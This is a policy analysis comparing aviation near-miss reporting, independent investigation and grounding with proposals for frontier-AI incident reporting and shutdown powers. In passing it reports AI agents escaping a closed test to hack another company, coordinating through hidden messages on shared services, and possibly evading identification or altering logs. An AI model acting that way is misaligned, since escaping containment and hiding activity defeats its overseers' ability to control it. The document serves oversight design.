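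An administration can also misuse a shutdown power by refusing to use it on a company it favours. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval to stop a model but lets only Commerce ask for it, so a judge can't correct such a refusal. Suppose Commerce would act in 60% of the cases that justify a halt. If a second authority were equally likely to act and decided independently, at least one would act in 1 − 0.4^2 = 84% of those cases. But if each would wrongly try to halt 5% of safe models, almost 10% of them would face a wrongful attempt. A judge could reject many of those attempts, which makes a second authority less risky in a system like Anthropic's than in one where officials act alone.

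## Aviation's record with near-miss reports, independent investigation and grounding

American aviation is the most common comparison in proposals for AI incident reporting. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and an independent board with no power to punish investigates accidents. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can ground an aircraft type without going to court first. Even so, some crashes have followed clear warnings, including the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2019 and a midair collision near Washington in 2025.

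### Near-miss reports outside the regulator

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association adds that the airline, United, had reported the incident and that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

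The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to receive the reports. The FAA's guidance circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that people would report more freely if NASA, rather than the FAA, handled the raw reports and kept reporters anonymous. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA funds it, and anyone can use it, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

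Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. NASA has no authority to correct hazards, so it alerts someone who does. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X on a stretch of pavement that pilots might mistake for an active taxiway.

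The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA counts over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, roughly one alert for every 280 reports. It says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight, and to the origins of collision-avoidance equipment. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

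The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. NASA called a surge in reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But NASA was comparing 2023 with 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. The 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly below the 2019 total.

### A narrow immunity

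The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA forwards those reports with the names attached. The FAA can still act on a violation it discovers another way, for example from radar records.

In that case, the reporter can still avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew, or should have known, about it. The violation stays on record. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a ruling that shows how narrow this protection is. A pilot lost the waiver because his conduct, although not deliberate, was not inadvertent either.

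Under these terms, OpenAI would have gained protection by giving an early warning, but not by reporting the attack on Hugging Face, which would have counted as an accident. If the 10 days had started with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 7 July, the day it resumed its hacking tests. The words "should have been aware" would also have weakened the excuse that one team's knowledge never reached the people in charge.

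### Investigators without the power to punish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and certain serious incidents. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress moved it out of the department in 1974, reasoning that investigators had to be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board determines an accident's probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine a manufacturer, ground an aircraft or make the FAA follow its advice. It also hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties.

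The National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the regulator, the FAA, so its investigators can fault the FAA without criticising their own agency. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, causing eight minor injuries. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane. They blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and found that the FAA's ineffective inspections had contributed.

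The NTSB says recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed across all forms of transport. In aviation alone, the board closed 17 recommendations as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable in 2025.

Collecting reports achieves little unless someone has to analyse them and act on the result, as the Washington collision shows. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found thousands of earlier cases in which helicopters and airliners had come unsafely close there, according to Bloomberg's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington*. AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) describes a very similar near miss in 2013 and a regional supervisor's request in 2023 to reduce the airport's traffic,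 which the FAA refused.

Transport officials acted immediately on urgent recommendations that the board made five weeks after the collision. The board also wants aircraft in busy airspace to carry receivers that warn of nearby traffic, but this costlier proposal has made less progress. The receivers could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. By September 2026 the FAA had not said whether it would require them, and the board had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). The FAA's head said the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers, who were deadlocked over two rival bills (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

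### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA authorises manufacturers' own employees to do much of the work of certifying new aircraft, partly because it lacks the staff to do it all. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the system.

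On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The plane had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor the software was using and landed safely. However, their written report left out important details, including how they had regained control, so the next crew did not get the warning they needed.

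Most of the pilots flying the plane learned that the software existed only after the crash. In November the FAA ordered airlines to tell crews how to respond to the fault, and Boeing began working on a correction. An internal FAA analysis the next month estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected it, but the FAA let the planes keep flying.

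On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash, and did not lift its order until November 2020.

Delegating the checks to Boeing's engineers may have been reasonable, since they knew the aircraft best, but the FAA failed to make sure that it learned of an important change. AI authorities could make the same mistake, because developers write their own safety frameworks and, under Illinois's law, choose and pay their auditors.

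The FAA already had the power to ground the plane after the first crash, so its delay came from how officials judged the evidence. It moved much faster in 2024, when it grounded similar 737-9s the day after a panel blew out of one, although nobody had died. Giving an AI regulator the power to shut down models would not prevent a delay like the first one. A law could reduce the risk by requiring officials to decide within a few days of a serious incident whether to halt the model, and to publish their reasons.

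### GovAI's seven recommendations

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief published on 18 September 2026, Zaheed Kara uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for changes to American state laws and EU rules. Kara points out that the EU rules did not require an outside investigation of the breach or oblige OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers. The table compares the brief's recommendations with aviation's record.

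| GovAI's recommendation | What aviation's record suggests |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Supports collecting them, but cuts against relying on compulsion alone |
| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Mostly silent |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Supports |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Supports the aim, but silent on the method |
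| Specify what data developers must preserve | Supports |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Supports a narrow version |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Supports, but cuts against relying on advice without enforcement |

The case for near-miss reports is that together they can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, while an accident reveals one failure, as Hoefer points out. The EU's Code already requires signatories to take near misses into account, though not to report each one. In aviation, operators must notify the NTSB immediately of certain listed events, such as a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. Most other near misses are reported to NASA voluntarily.

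The Frontier Model Forum (2026) prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Aviation supports this less than it seems to, because pilots have a strong reason to report, since they want to protect their licences, and a developer facing a small fine has much less reason. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, which is closer to what aviation does. For AI, the mandatory list could include an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, and a voluntary channel could cover events that nobody thought to list.

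Aviation offers little guidance on internal testing. A pilot's mistake in a simulator can't damage a real aircraft, whereas OpenAI's agents left their test and broke into another company. A test flight is a closer comparison, since it shares airspace with other aircraft, and aviation authorities don't ignore a crash just because the flight was a test. That supports applying GovAI's recommendation to tests that affect outsiders, but it doesn't settle how much a developer should report about failures it contained.

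The record on independent investigation is stronger. The NTSB could examine Boeing's management and the FAA's supervision. An investigation on a company's terms might exclude such subjects, as METR's investigation at OpenAI excluded the company's response. An AI investigator should also be independent of the regulator, whose own oversight may have contributed to an incident. CSET has proposed a separate agency for this purpose, but creating one would not guarantee published findings. Worldwide, investigators released final reports on only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and on about 41% of the fatal ones, according to Airways, citing the Flight Safety Foundation.

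Aircraft carry registration numbers, and many broadcast their identity and position. But even a good identification system depends on people using it, and the helicopter in the Washington collision was not making these broadcasts. AI agents are harder to identify. Hugging Face did not learn until 20 July whose agents had attacked it, and an agent could evade identification by removing its label or using someone else's account.

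Aviation's use of flight recorders supports requiring AI developers to preserve data, and the Alaska Airlines accident shows why the rules need to be specific. The NTSB lists the loss of the cockpit audio among the safety issues in that accident. The recorder overwrote the audio because nobody stopped it in time. For AI, a rule should set how long a developer keeps its logs and who must suspend routine deletion after an incident. It should also require the logs to be kept where AI agents can't alter them, a safeguard aviation doesn't need because a plane can't rewrite its own flight data.

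The value of a safe harbour depends on the penalty it removes. Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical developer, discovers that it has broken a safety rule and has a 25% chance of being caught if it keeps quiet. If it would pay the maximum fine whether it reported the breach or was caught, reporting would cost more on average than keeping quiet. The difference would be $450 million under the EU's $600 million maximum (75% of $600 million), but only $750,000 under California's $1 million maximum. A safe harbour could therefore change Kestrel's decision in Europe, but would make little difference in California unless it also offered some protection against lawsuits.

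Legislators would have to exclude serious harm and deliberate violations from the waiver, as the FAA does, or companies could avoid penalties for them by filing reports. They should probably protect individual engineers too. The FAA's waiver covers the person who files the report, and the OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May might have used a similar channel even if their managers had not.

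The NTSB's main weakness is that the FAA can refuse its recommendations, although the board publicly tracks whether the FAA follows them. GovAI's last recommendation addresses this weakness. An AI investigator could leave enforcement to a regulator, as the NTSB does, if the law required the regulator either to set a deadline for each necessary repair or to explain publicly why it disagreed.

### How other industries collect reports

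Aviation is one of nine industries that Wei and Heim studied, along with nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their framework compares reporting systems on seven points: their goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards.

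The industries differ greatly in where their information comes from. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs three systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. American drug regulators use one main system, MedWatch, with different forms for different people. Pesticides can hurt both farm workers and distant consumers, so information about them comes from poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments, among others.

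Extra sources can be useful even when one reporting channel works well. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central channel, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%.

Frontier AI needs elements of several of these systems. As in a nuclear plant, only staff may know about a failure that stays inside the company. If an agent escapes, the victim may know more than the developer, as Hugging Face did. Public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to learn from them, and Wei and Heim think these databases need more support from industry and government. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond such independent databases.

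### Where the analogy is weak

NASA's confidentiality would be harder to copy in AI because there are so few developers. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports in February 2026, so removing a name and an airline usually hides the reporter. If only eight companies train frontier models, a description of an unusual test might identify one of them to anyone who works in the field. An AI reporting body could delay publication or combine several cases, but the lessons would then be less timely or less precise.

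If eight developers each reported 50 near misses a year, they would produce 400 reports a year, slightly fewer than NASA received on an average working day in 2023. Experts could examine each report closely, but 400 would be too few to reveal rare patterns reliably. The aviation industry also learns from accidents. Airliners had 551 from 2020 to 2024, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). AI developers have a much shorter record of accidents to learn from.

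AI also changes faster than aircraft do. The NTSB took more than 17 months to complete its report on the Alaska Airlines accident, which was reasonable for an aircraft that may fly for decades, but an AI developer might have replaced its model several times by then. Some lessons would still apply, because a shared service that lets agents communicate is a hazard whichever model they run on. Lessons about why a particular model acted as it did may become outdated sooner. Like the NTSB with its urgent recommendations, AI investigators could issue early warnings within weeks and a full explanation later.

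There is no agreed list of AI failures, which makes it hard to decide what to report and to compare cases. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting such incidents. Aviation has not solved this problem either. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators in 2026 that the FAA still needed a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. But NASA's reporting system has worked for fifty years by accepting any report that someone thinks is worth filing, then classifying it.

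Commercial rivalry may be the hardest difference between aviation and AI to overcome. Airlines compete, but a report about a confusing approach to Dulles gives a competitor no commercial advantage. A detailed account of an AI incident could reveal how a company trains its models or show an attacker how to get past its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how developers use the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share such information.

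A neutral body could reduce this problem by publishing the remedy without a full account of the incident. After the first sighting in May, it could have told every developer to check whether agents were leaving one another messages on shared software services. That warning would have revealed almost nothing about OpenAI's models.
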